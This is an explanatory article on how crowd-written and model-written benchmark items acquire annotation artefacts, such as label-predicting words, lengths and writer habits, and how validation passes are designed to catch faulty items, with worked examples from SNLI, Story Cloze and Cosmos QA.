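# Annotation artefacts in crowdsourced benchmarks and what validation by extra workers catches

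## Crowd-written benchmarks, their artefacts and the validation pass

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. A model's score is usually the percentage of its answers that match the known ones. Crowd workers wrote the questions for many well-known benchmarks. Researchers hire these workers through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay them per task. Most have no training in linguistics or test design.

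An item is a question and its answer, and the worker who writes it is the writer. Before releasing the benchmark, its builders usually send the items to other workers, the validators, who answer or judge them. This check is the validation pass. The gold label is the answer that the benchmark finally counts as correct, and a model that disagrees with it loses the point even if the model is right.

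Benchmark items come from several sources, including crowd workers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 43.3% used newly handcrafted items, 42.6% used data from older benchmarks and 31.2% used text from language models. Most combined sources. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Crowd workers wrote five of them, and most of the others came from student exams.

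Benchmark builders use crowd workers partly because they cost less. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that experts tend to write test questions about what interests experts, and that lay writers with short instructions are less likely to. Some tasks also have no natural supply of questions. For example, published sentences don't normally come paired with sentences that contradict them, so a builder who wants such pairs has to get someone to write them.

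### From a photo caption to a finished item

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of a second, the hypothesis. The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus is a collection of such sentence pairs. Under the definitions in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), the hypothesis is an entailment if it must be true whenever the premise is, a contradiction if it must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral if neither holds.

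Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, to provide enough sentence pairs to train neural networks. It has 570,152 pairs, whereas the hand-labelled sets of the time, from a series of textual entailment challenges, had fewer than a thousand examples each.

The premises came from the Flickr30k corpus, which holds about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Crowd workers, rather than the photographers, wrote them for an earlier project, so the captions literally describe what a picture shows, without the personal remarks people add to their own photos, such as "our trip to the coast".

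A worker on Mechanical Turk saw one caption, without its photo, and wrote three new captions for the same picture, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true. They gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false, because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. The form also had an optional box for reporting problems and a link to a page of frequent questions. As the work went on, that page was expanded and came to include a warning against using the same sentence for many different captions, which a few workers had done.

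About 2,500 people took part, without an annotation manual. *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016) counts the lack of a manual as a strength, because the labels then reflect what ordinary readers take a sentence to mean. Since every worker filled all three boxes, the three labels came out in equal numbers.

Basing a sentence pair on a single photo helps settle whether both sentences describe the same event. Suppose one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reports that it sank in the Atlantic. If both report the same event, they contradict each other. If they may report two events, the pair is neutral. A dataset builder who always assumes one event has to accept that a sentence about a court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch, and one who never assumes it finds hardly any contradictions. The photo fixes the scene, so a writer given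 a caption about a dog lying in the grass can safely suppose that any dog in the new sentence is that dog. Bowman and colleagues say that this greatly reduces the problem without removing it.

Validation came next: four further workers labelled each pair that went through it. With the writer's own label this made five votes, and a label that at least three of the five had chosen became the gold label. Here is one finished item, as it appears on the corpus's website, the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*:

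| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | An older and younger man smiling. |
| Hypothesis | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. |
| Votes (the writer's first) | neutral, neutral, entailment, neutral, neutral |
| Gold label | neutral |

The caption neither mentions cats nor rules them out, so the hypothesis might or might not describe the photo. One validator disagreed, but the other four votes decided the label.

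For release, the builders split the pairs into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (checking a model while still working on it) and 10,000 for the final test. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one part, and every development and test pair had been through the validation pass.

The steps are source text, writing prompt, writer, validators, gold label and release. Other builders have kept this sequence but changed individual steps. Williams and colleagues moved the SNLI writing task from captions to ten kinds of written and spoken English, from travel guides to telephone calls, and asked for sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect about a situation. In *BNLI*, Haque, Yasin and colleagues (2025) built a Bengali corpus by having 60 students write hypotheses for translated SNLI captions. Software then flagged doubtful pairs for five linguists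 to review. In the Turkish set of *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), a language model writes the three hypotheses and people only validate them. They may correct a label or discard a pair, but they may not rewrite the hypotheses.

### The same steps for a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice item has a question, one right option and several wrong ones, called distractors. The writer also has to invent tempting distractors, whereas an NLI writer composes only the hypothesis, because the label names are the same for every item.

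*Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) describes a reading comprehension benchmark based on paragraphs from personal blogs. For 70 cents a paragraph, a worker wrote up to two questions that needed some common sense to answer, each with one or two correct answers and three incorrect ones. The instructions recommended borrowing few words from the paragraph for the correct answer and many for the distractors, so that a program could not just pick the option that most resembled the text. Workers also had to keep all the options similar in length and style.

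In one finished item, the blogger finds it humbling to need help every morning with clothes, shoes and hair. The question is "What's a possible reason the writer needed someone to dress him every morning?" and the correct answer is that he has a physical disability. The distractors are that he dislikes putting effort into such tasks, that he is bad at doing his own hair, and "None of the above choices". The builders added the last distractor themselves, using it to replace the weakest crowd-written one in a random 70% of the questions that passed validation.

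Three validators then looked at each question with its options. A question was kept if at least two of them picked the intended answer and all three found the paragraph, the question and the options acceptable.

Crowdsourced benchmarks can be built carefully. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 freelance writers for *QuALITY*, a benchmark with articles of about 5,000 tokens. Most of the writers had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, and each wrote ten four-option questions per article. A separate group of 45 Mechanical Turk workers read the whole article, answered the questions, reported whether each had a single best answer, and named the most tempting distractor. The researchers passed these distractor choices back to the writers as feedback.

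### A fault in one item and a fault in the whole set

Two different things can go wrong, and a toy benchmark of ten items shows both. Each item pairs a caption with a statement, and a model has to say whether the statement is true or false of the scene the caption describes. The table gives two editions. In the wrong-answer edition, one gold label is mistaken. In the "not" edition, every gold label is right, but the word "not" appears only in false statements.

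| | Caption | Wrong-answer edition | Gold label | "Not" edition | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dog runs along a beach. | An animal is outdoors. | true | An animal is outdoors. | true |
| 2 | A woman reads on a train. | The woman is not asleep. | true | The woman is awake. | true |
| 3 | Two men play chess. | The men are playing a game. | true | The men are playing a game. | true |
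| 4 | A boy climbs a tree. | The boy is not in bed. | true | The boy is off the ground. | true |
| 5 | A girl eats an apple. | The girl is eating fruit. | false (a mistake) | The girl is eating fruit. | true |
| 6 | A baby sleeps in a cot. | The baby is not asleep. | false | The baby is not asleep. | false |
| 7 | A man swims in a lake. | The man is not in the water. | false | The man is not in the water. | false |
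| 8 | A cat sits on a wall. | The cat is running. | false | The cat is not sitting. | false |
| 9 | Three women sing on a stage. | The women are silent. | false | The women are not singing. | false |
| 10 | A bus stops in the rain. | The weather is dry. | false | The weather is dry. | false |

A model that understands every caption scores 9 out of 10 on the wrong-answer edition, because it answers "true" to item 5 and is marked wrong. A crude program that never looks at the captions, and answers "false" if the statement contains "not" and "true" otherwise, also scores 9 out of 10 on the "not" edition, missing only the bus in the rain. On the wrong-answer edition it scores 4, which is about what guessing would get. A score of 9 can therefore come from a model that understands every caption or from a program that never looks at them.

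The pattern in the "not" edition is an annotation artefact, a regularity left in a dataset by the way its items were written that makes it possible to predict the right answer without doing the task. The name comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, who attributed such patterns to the way the writing task steers workers' choice of words. They point out that artefacts do not make any particular example incorrect. Unlike a wrong gold label, an artefact is a fault of the set rather than of an item. Items 6 to 9 are all perfectly good, and the trouble is only that nothing in the set balances them.

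Besides plain mistakes, Bowman and Dahl count an item as faulty if its instructions were too vague to settle the answer or if sensible people differ on it. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. A multiple-choice item has the equivalent fault when a distractor is just as correct as the official answer.

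A mislabelled item lowers the score of a model that answers it correctly, and it can change the order of models that are close together. Suppose a weaker model reads nine of the captions correctly and gets the apple wrong. It scores 10 on the wrong-answer edition and beats a model that reads all ten correctly. When models were poor, a few such items hardly mattered, because the models made far more errors of their own. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) argue that this no longer holds for choosing the right dictionary sense of a word. The best models now make so few errors on this task that mistakes in the gold labels can decide which of them comes out ahead.

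Artefacts, by contrast, inflate the score, because a model can earn some of its points by picking up the writers' habits. SNLI turned out to have this problem, so a model can do well on it without seeing the premise. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) stress in *Judging by the Cover* that ordinary accuracy does not reveal this inflation on benchmarks that offer one correct and one incorrect answer. A developer who trains on such a benchmark may see the score rise and believe in good faith that the model has improved.

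The two faults also differ in who could find them. One careful person who reads the caption about the apple will see that the gold label is wrong, and the builder can then correct or drop the item. Ten careful people could each read one of the ten items in the "not" edition, and all ten would rightly agree with the gold label. The pattern shows only when somebody compares the items and counts. Dropping a single item does not fix this fault, since the crude program still gets 8 out of 9 without item 6.

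In multiple-choice benchmarks, a reader can sometimes spot a possible clue in a single item. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about recycling whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A guesser might choose the can just because it is the only drink, and would be right. But whether "pick the odd one out" is a useful rule depends on how often the odd option is right across the whole benchmark, which a validator looking at one question cannot know.

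## How the writing task gives rise to artefacts

Benchmark writers leave clues to the correct answer, usually without meaning to, when many of them make the same small decisions, such as adding "not" to a caption when the form asks for a false sentence. Researchers have traced these decisions to the pace of the work, the examples in the instructions, and the difference between writing a right answer and a wrong one. Clues also arise because a few people often write most of the items. Language models that replace human writers also leave clues, sometimes stronger ones.

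### Shortcuts that save time

A worker who gets a fixed sum per item earns more per hour by writing faster. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, blame this incentive for workers' reuse of one pattern across many items. Each of the three SNLI sentences can be written quickly by formula. For the true sentence, the worker can make the caption vaguer. The possibly true sentence needs one detail that the caption leaves open, and the false one needs a denial or an activity that rules out the one in the caption.

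One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." In the neutral hypothesis, she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction she is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

Gururangan and colleagues looked for traces of such recipes in the training items of SNLI and of MultiNLI, the corpus that Williams and colleagues built with the same writing task. They ranked the words in the hypotheses by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly each word is associated with a label. The table lists some of the words that stood out and the habits that may explain them.

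| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, outside, animal, instrument, (at) least | some, something, sometimes, various | Put a general word for a specific one ("animal" for "dog") and a loose amount for a number |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many, most | Add a description, a superlative or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | never, no, nothing | Deny the premise, or name something incompatible with it |

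Some of these words depend on the source text. "Outdoors" is typical of descriptions of personal photos. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" probably ranks high because so many of the photos show dogs.

Hypothesis length also differs by label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed, compared with a third if labels were evenly spread. The differences are smaller in MultiNLI, perhaps because its sources are more varied. Some SNLI workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

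The five words most typical of contradiction each appear in only 0.1% to 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 0.1% to 7.6% of MultiNLI's. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that workers used many different shortcuts. A rare phrase can still be a very reliable clue to the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrases "nobody is" and "nobody has" occurred only in contradictions, and attributes this to how easy such sentences are to write. Given a caption about a boy in a large pool, a worker can write "Nobody is in a pool" with hardly any thought.

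The writers' speed is a likely explanation, but Gururangan and colleagues inferred the shortcuts from the finished sentences and did not watch or time anyone. Slow, careful writers would probably produce part of the pattern too, because an entailed sentence cannot add anything to the premise and so tends to be shorter and more general.

*Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) argues that researchers are too quick to blame such patterns on the workers. It discusses SQuAD, a reading benchmark whose workers wrote five questions about each Wikipedia paragraph and highlighted the answers. The form told them to use their own words, but it didn't explain how or why to vary the questions from one paragraph to the next, even though the paragraphs resembled one another. Later researchers found shortcuts and imitation in SQuAD. A benchmark builder who sees this may look for better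 workers, but changing the task would be the effective fix.

### The examples in the instructions

The SNLI instructions give an example about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence, "There are animals outdoors", changes dogs to animals and the field to outdoors, and drops the number. All three habits help distinguish entailed hypotheses throughout the corpus. The possibly true sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses help distinguish neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the workers. The false sentence puts the pets on a couch, and in a third of SNLI's training data, 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions.

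But workers might have chosen these words without seeing the example. A couch is an obvious choice for a worker who has to contradict a description of someone outdoors. To show that the example matters, one would have to compare benchmarks that used different examples, or run the same task without examples.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, obtained the original instructions for 14 English benchmarks, most of them question-answering sets. The instructions typically contained about eight examples. For each benchmark, the researchers looked for repeated runs of two or more words in the examples, merged close variants and took the most common run as the dominant pattern. They then searched the finished benchmark for that pattern. On average, it appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the finished items.

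| Benchmark | What it tests | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration part) | common sense about time | "How long did ...", "How long is ..." | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | counting and arithmetic on a paragraph | "How many yards ...", "How many field goals ..." | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | working out who or what a phrase refers to | "What is the name ...", "What is the full name ..." | 36.4% | 60% |
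| Cosmos QA | common sense about blog posts | "What may ...", "What is ..." | 87.5% | 38.4% |

Quoref is one of five benchmarks in which the pattern was more common in the items than in the examples. These five had relatively many examples, so adding more does not solve the problem by itself.

Some of the patterns are so ordinary that their frequency proves little. Any English question set would include questions that begin with "What is". Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They contrast QASC, where the pattern is "What is" and its variants, with HotpotQA, another benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. However, the pattern they searched for in HotpotQA also covers questions that begin with "What is", which weakens the comparison.

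Their small experiment is better evidence because only the examples changed. They asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions under the instructions of MC-TACO and Quoref, with or without the examples. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without them. "What is the name" fell from 32% to 8% of the Quoref questions when the examples were removed. The students also used more distinct patterns without examples, 10 instead of 4 for duration and 9 instead of 5 for Quoref. The sample was small, and the students were not crowd workers. The subject of the questions also affects their wording, since more than a third of the duration questions used "how long" even without examples.

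Much of what Parmar and colleagues found makes a benchmark narrower without making its answers guessable, because a repeated opening such as "how long" does not by itself reveal the answer. In SNLI, by contrast, each example sentence illustrated one label, so a writer who copied its form also copied a clue to the label.

A narrow benchmark can still overstate a model's ability. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks and compared their scores on test items with and without the dominant pattern. They used F1, which measures how well an answer matches the gold answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The smaller models averaged 56.4 on items with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. The gap was smaller for larger models, which averaged 54.8 and 53.4. When the training data contained only items with the pattern, the smaller models scored 55.9 on such items and 42.2 on the others,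 so they had partly learned the pattern.

### Writing a right answer and writing a wrong one

Story Cloze is a benchmark of common sense in which a model reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between a sensible ending and one that isn't. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) studied it in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* because its text came from three writing tasks. Some workers wrote a complete five-sentence story. Others read the first four sentences of someone else's story and wrote a new right ending and a new wrong one.

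In one story, John likes a girl at work and acts silly to get her attention. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him. The original ending is "She feels flattered and asks John on a date." In the new right ending, the girl finds this charming and gives him a second chance. The new wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

The builders of Story Cloze had taken precautions. The same worker wrote both new endings, so that differences in style between workers could not distinguish them. Each ending had to be realistic on its own. Other workers then rated the complete stories, and the builders kept only those for which both endings were rated as intended. The builders also tried nine simple programs, some based on surface features, which scored about as well as guessing.

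Schwartz and colleagues nevertheless found differences between the endings. Original endings averaged 11 words, new right endings 8.75 and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns, fewer uses of "and" and more negative words such as "hates", and they more often opened with a name. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of single endings, without the story. Its accuracy was 64.5% for right versus wrong endings, 68.5% for original versus new right endings, and 75.6% for original versus wrong endings. Guessing would give 50% in each case.

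On the benchmark itself, where the model has to choose between two endings, the classifier picked the right one in 72.4% of the items without reading any story. The best system of the time scored only 2.3 points higher, and published results had taken about a year to pass 60%. Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel, working separately in the same year, reached 72.5% from the endings alone.

The same person wrote both endings of a pair, so the difference lay in what the writer was asked to write. Schwartz and colleagues compare this with research on lying, which has found that deceptive texts tend to be shorter and more negative, with fewer pronouns. They suggest that writing something incoherent on purpose puts the writer in a different state of mind, though they did not test this. They also point to COPA, an older benchmark of common sense whose writers had to be brief and avoid names and slang.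 Their classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to chance, although the benchmark's smaller size may be part of the reason.

Sensible endings also differ measurably depending on whether the writer is finishing their own story (the original endings) or somebody else's (the new right endings). So a benchmark can acquire a clue to the right answer whenever its right and wrong answers are written in different situations, even if every answer is well written.

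Multiple-choice writers face much the same switch when they go from the correct option to the distractors.

### A few writers and many items

Artefacts can arise even when a benchmark has many writers. SNLI had about 2,500, and they converged on the same habits. Many benchmarks have few writers because their builders prefer to give most of the work to a small group of reliable workers, so the habits of individual workers can shape the whole dataset.

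Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined MultiNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, three benchmarks for which they knew who had written each item. OpenBookQA workers wrote multiple-choice questions from a given scientific fact, and CommonsenseQA workers wrote questions connecting two everyday concepts. In all three benchmarks, a few people wrote most of the items, and a single worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

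Geva and colleagues used BERT, at the time one of the strongest language models, in all the tests. They first added a code identifying the writer to the front of each item. The code should not have helped if the items were free of personal habits. It raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The model might not need the code if it can recognise a writer from the text. So it was next trained to name the author of an item, choosing among the five most productive writers and "other". On CommonsenseQA it recognised the top five well, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its F1 score was 0.8 for the most productive writer of OpenBookQA and stayed below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

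They then split each benchmark by writer, so that the model trained on some people's items and was tested on other people's. For comparison, they used random splits of the same size, in which the same writers appeared in both the training and test sets. In one version of the writer split, they held out groups of five writers who had each written only a few items.

| | MultiNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
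|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Accuracy without the writer's code | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's code | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change in accuracy on five unseen writers, lowest and highest of five groups | −4.6 to +2.5 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |

The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA comes from the smallest group, which has about 44 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain. But all five OpenBookQA groups fell by at least 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The other two benchmarks showed both increases and decreases.

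A model may score poorly on an unseen writer's questions because it never learned that person's habits, or because the questions are hard. To distinguish these explanations, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's items into the training set, removing other items to keep its size the same. These few examples should raise accuracy a lot if the model was unfamiliar with the writer, but barely if the questions are just hard. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for each of the top five writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MultiNLI. Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI was less affected because it is larger and its work was spread more evenly among writers.

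The control rules out difficulty as the main explanation, but it does not show exactly what the model learned. One person's questions may share favourite topics as well as phrasing, and learning either would help a model answer that person's other questions. A habit is an artefact in the strict sense only when it correlates with the right answer. If someone who wrote a quarter of a benchmark always made the correct option the most precise one, a model could learn to pick the most precise option and answer that quarter correctly without any scientific knowledge.

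### When a language model writes the items

Language models can write benchmark items quickly and cheaply, and they have no hourly earnings to maximise. They may also already be writing some of the items attributed to people. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) cites an estimate that between 33% and 46% of the crowd workers on one summarisation task had probably used a language model.

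Proebsting and Poliak repeated the SNLI writing task with language models instead of crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions as the workers, along with a third of the training captions, and collected three hypotheses for each caption. When they checked 300 pairs from each source themselves, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's.

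The models used the same strategies as people. Their entailed sentences were full of "person", "outdoors" and "activity", their neutral sentences added friends, fun and intentions, and their contradictions named an incompatible activity. But the models repeated themselves far more. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, and 92% of those sentences were contradictions. In the human-written hypotheses for the same captions, the most common word of this kind was "sleeping", with 1,747 occurrences. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses therefore labelled 86% to 96% of the model-written items correctly, compared with 72% in SNLI.

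The models also relied on the instructions. Sentences beginning with "There", like the prompt's example "There are animals outdoors", were almost always entailments in Mistral's set, where the word occurred 16,707 times. The fuller account of the experiment, Proebsting and Poliak's *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), notes that "There" does not signal entailment in the human-written SNLI. Mistral seems to have picked up the example's first word as well as the general habits that human workers took from it.

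These were models from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered, so the figures are for raw text rather than a finished benchmark. Newer work suggests that models still write alike. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared distractors from several language models and found that they resembled one another and generally differed from the human-written ones. A builder who uses several models for variety may get less of it than from several people.

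A shared writing style harms a benchmark most when a model writes only the wrong answers. Story Cloze had a similar problem even though the same person wrote both the right and wrong endings. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs a conclusion taken from existing research questions with a false answer from a language model. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, including its length and its counts of negations and hedges, but not the question. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for MedHallu was 0.821 with all six features and 0.710 with length alone. For MultiNLI and SNLI, whose hypotheses were all written by people, the six features gave 0.641 and 0.591.

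The most extreme case in their audit was HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with hallucinated ones. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the AUC is 0.973. HaluBench, another benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, so those examples contain the same clue.

A model may also be better at spotting the right answer among distractors it wrote itself. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, and a second model checked that each distractor was definitely wrong. Given the four options without the question, Sonnet 4.6 chose the right one 38.1% of the time, against 27.4% with the human-written distractors and 25% for guessing. With so few questions, the 38.1% and 27.4% scores are statistically compatible,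 and Ovcharov does not treat the effect as established. The problem is easy to avoid by not testing a model on distractors written by its own family.

Even valid model-written questions may be easier than human ones. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions for passages from two reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA, the second of which tests understanding of negation. The model wrote few acceptable questions from the original crowd-worker instructions, so the team rewrote the prompts over several rounds and added automatic filters. After these changes, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid by the original guidelines. When 16 language-processing researchers compared human and model-written questions side by side, they preferred the model's slightly more often.

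Models scored higher on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones. GPT-4o answered 69.8% of the human-written CondaQA questions correctly and 84.1% of the model-written ones, and its F1 score on DROP rose from 61.7 to 84.8. Gill and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suspect that the model's questions either follow systematic patterns or lack human inventiveness. A question can also be easy without containing an artefact. Faulty items do not explain the gap, since one of the researchers had judged every model-written question valid and at least two of three human answerers had agreed on its answer.

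## Designing the validation pass

A benchmark builder first has to decide whether to pay for validation, since the same money could buy more items from writers. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend a validation pass but advise builders with small budgets to weigh it against collecting more items. They examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Of those whose creators had people write or label the data, 41% reported a validation step. Human validation was much rarer for data that programs had collected or labelled, and only 16 of 293 such publications reported it.

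These figures depend on what researchers reported, so the true shares may be higher. But Klie and colleagues consider their results optimistic because they took their sample from Papers With Code, a website that listed datasets and was skewed towards popular ones. They rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the publications, often because the publication described the process very briefly or not at all.

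Balepur and colleagues looked for any kind of quality control in 39 papers on multiple-choice benchmarks from 2013 to 2025, and nine (23%) reported none. Several builders had taken their questions from human exams and assumed that these were sound. The other 77% did not necessarily use validators, because any reported check counted.

### Answering afresh or reviewing an answer

SNLI's validators saw only the premise and hypothesis, in batches of five pairs, and labelled each pair without knowing which label the writer had intended. Klie and colleagues' survey calls this indirect validation. Validators do a related task instead of judging whether the item is correct, and the item is considered doubtful if their result differs from the writer's. For a multiple-choice question, the related task is to pick the best answer. Only 25 publications in the survey reported this kind of validation.

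The toy benchmark's apple item shows the advantage of hiding the gold label from validators. A validator who sees only the caption "A girl eats an apple" and the statement "The girl is eating fruit" will answer "true", and the mismatch with the gold label exposes the mistake. If "false" is already filled in, a hurried reviewer may not notice the error or object to it.

Reviewing existing annotations is quicker than writing new ones, which takes too long for some tasks. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had this problem in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, which covers 1,482 tweets about immigration and Covid-19. Their annotators had to find enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, and write out the missing part. For example, someone who refuses a vaccine because they want children one day is relying on the unstated premise that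 vaccines cause infertility. The annotators managed about 7.5 tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours of this a day "excruciating". The plan was for all five to annotate every tweet, but instead at least three people annotated each tweet from scratch. Two validators then read those annotations and either picked the soundest or wrote their own version based on them.

The validators agreed with the original annotators more often than the original annotators had agreed with one another. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this to the validators choosing among existing reconstructions instead of having to produce one. They don't treat the higher agreement as evidence that the majority reading is correct, and they calculate their agreement figures from the original annotations alone.

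Showing reviewers an existing answer can greatly inflate agreement. Suppose a tweet can fairly be read in two ways, and 60% of careful readers would come up with reading A and 40% with reading B. Two readers working separately will agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A reviewer who sees one of the readings and asks only whether it is defensible will accept it every time. Agreement rises from 52% to 100%, although the tweet is just as ambiguous. If reading A is the reference answer, a model that gives reading B will still be marked wrong.

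Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the two approaches in *SATA-BENCH*, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with several correct options. At least two experienced annotators reviewed each of 1,650 questions, and a third settled disagreements. The form showed the original answer and four anonymous answers from language models, but reviewers were instructed to solve the question themselves before looking at these answers. They had to spend at least five minutes per question and could search the web but not use an AI assistant.

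This design relies on the reviewers' discipline, since they saw the answers on the same form as the question. The four answers came from Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini models, and Xu and colleagues later tested models from the same four families. If reviewers leaned on the answers they saw, the gold labels moved towards those models' answers. Measuring this effect would require a comparison with reviewers who saw no answers.

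### What validators can report

SNLI's validators had to choose one of three labels, even if a pair was garbled or its label depended on an unstated assumption. Such problems could only show up as split votes. Benchmark builders can avoid this by letting validators mark items as invalid, as Cosmos QA did.

Workers may overuse such an option because it takes less effort than finding an answer. *MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in building a benchmark of 1,315 questions that require facts from many Wikipedia pages. The researchers split each question into simple steps for workers to answer. Workers who could not find an answer in Wikipedia could mark the step as unanswerable but had to justify this briefly. They did so for 5,363 of about 90,000 steps. For 2,398 of these, the justification was missing or inadequate, so the researchers gave the step to a second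 worker. This left 4,083 unanswerable steps, so the second worker found an answer in just over half of the doubtful cases.

Builders can also ask workers to rate the questions. Before the expert review, Xu and colleagues had five workers rate their agreement that a question and its options were clearly written, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They kept a question only if more than 80% of the workers agreed or strongly agreed. Four favourable ratings out of five is exactly 80%, so read strictly, the rule requires all five.

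Clarity ratings are cheap, at 1.2 cents each in this case, and need no expertise, but they don't show whether the answer is correct. The apple item, for example, is perfectly clear, but its gold label is wrong. A builder also can't easily tell whether a rater read the question, because a rating has no correct answer to check it against.

A rubric lists specific faults for validators to look for. Balepur and colleagues used one with 19 rules that education researchers have applied to exam questions for about two decades. Under these rules, a question should have exactly one best answer, plausible distractors, no vague words such as "mostly", and any numerical options in order. *Assessing the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions Using GPT-4 and Rule-Based Methods* (2023) applied the same rubric to questions written by students and counted a question as unacceptable if it had two or more flaws.

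That cut-off may be too strict for benchmarks. Balepur and colleagues estimate that every item they checked in HellaSwag, a machine-generated test of common sense, breaks at least two of the rules, so none would pass. "None of the above" also counts as a flaw, though Cosmos QA includes it by design. Balepur and colleagues accept that it can be legitimate when a benchmark tests whether a model can reject all the other options.

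The rubric is more useful against artefacts than blind answering or clarity ratings because some of its rules concern clues to the right answer. One is that all the options should fit the question grammatically, and another is aimed at "convergence cues". For example, if the options are "red and round", "red and square", "blue and round" and "green and flat", a guesser can choose "red and round" because it shares a part with two other options. A validator with the rubric might notice this clue, but one who only answers the question has no reason to look for it. The rubric, too, will miss clues that only show up across many items.

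### How many votes, on how many items

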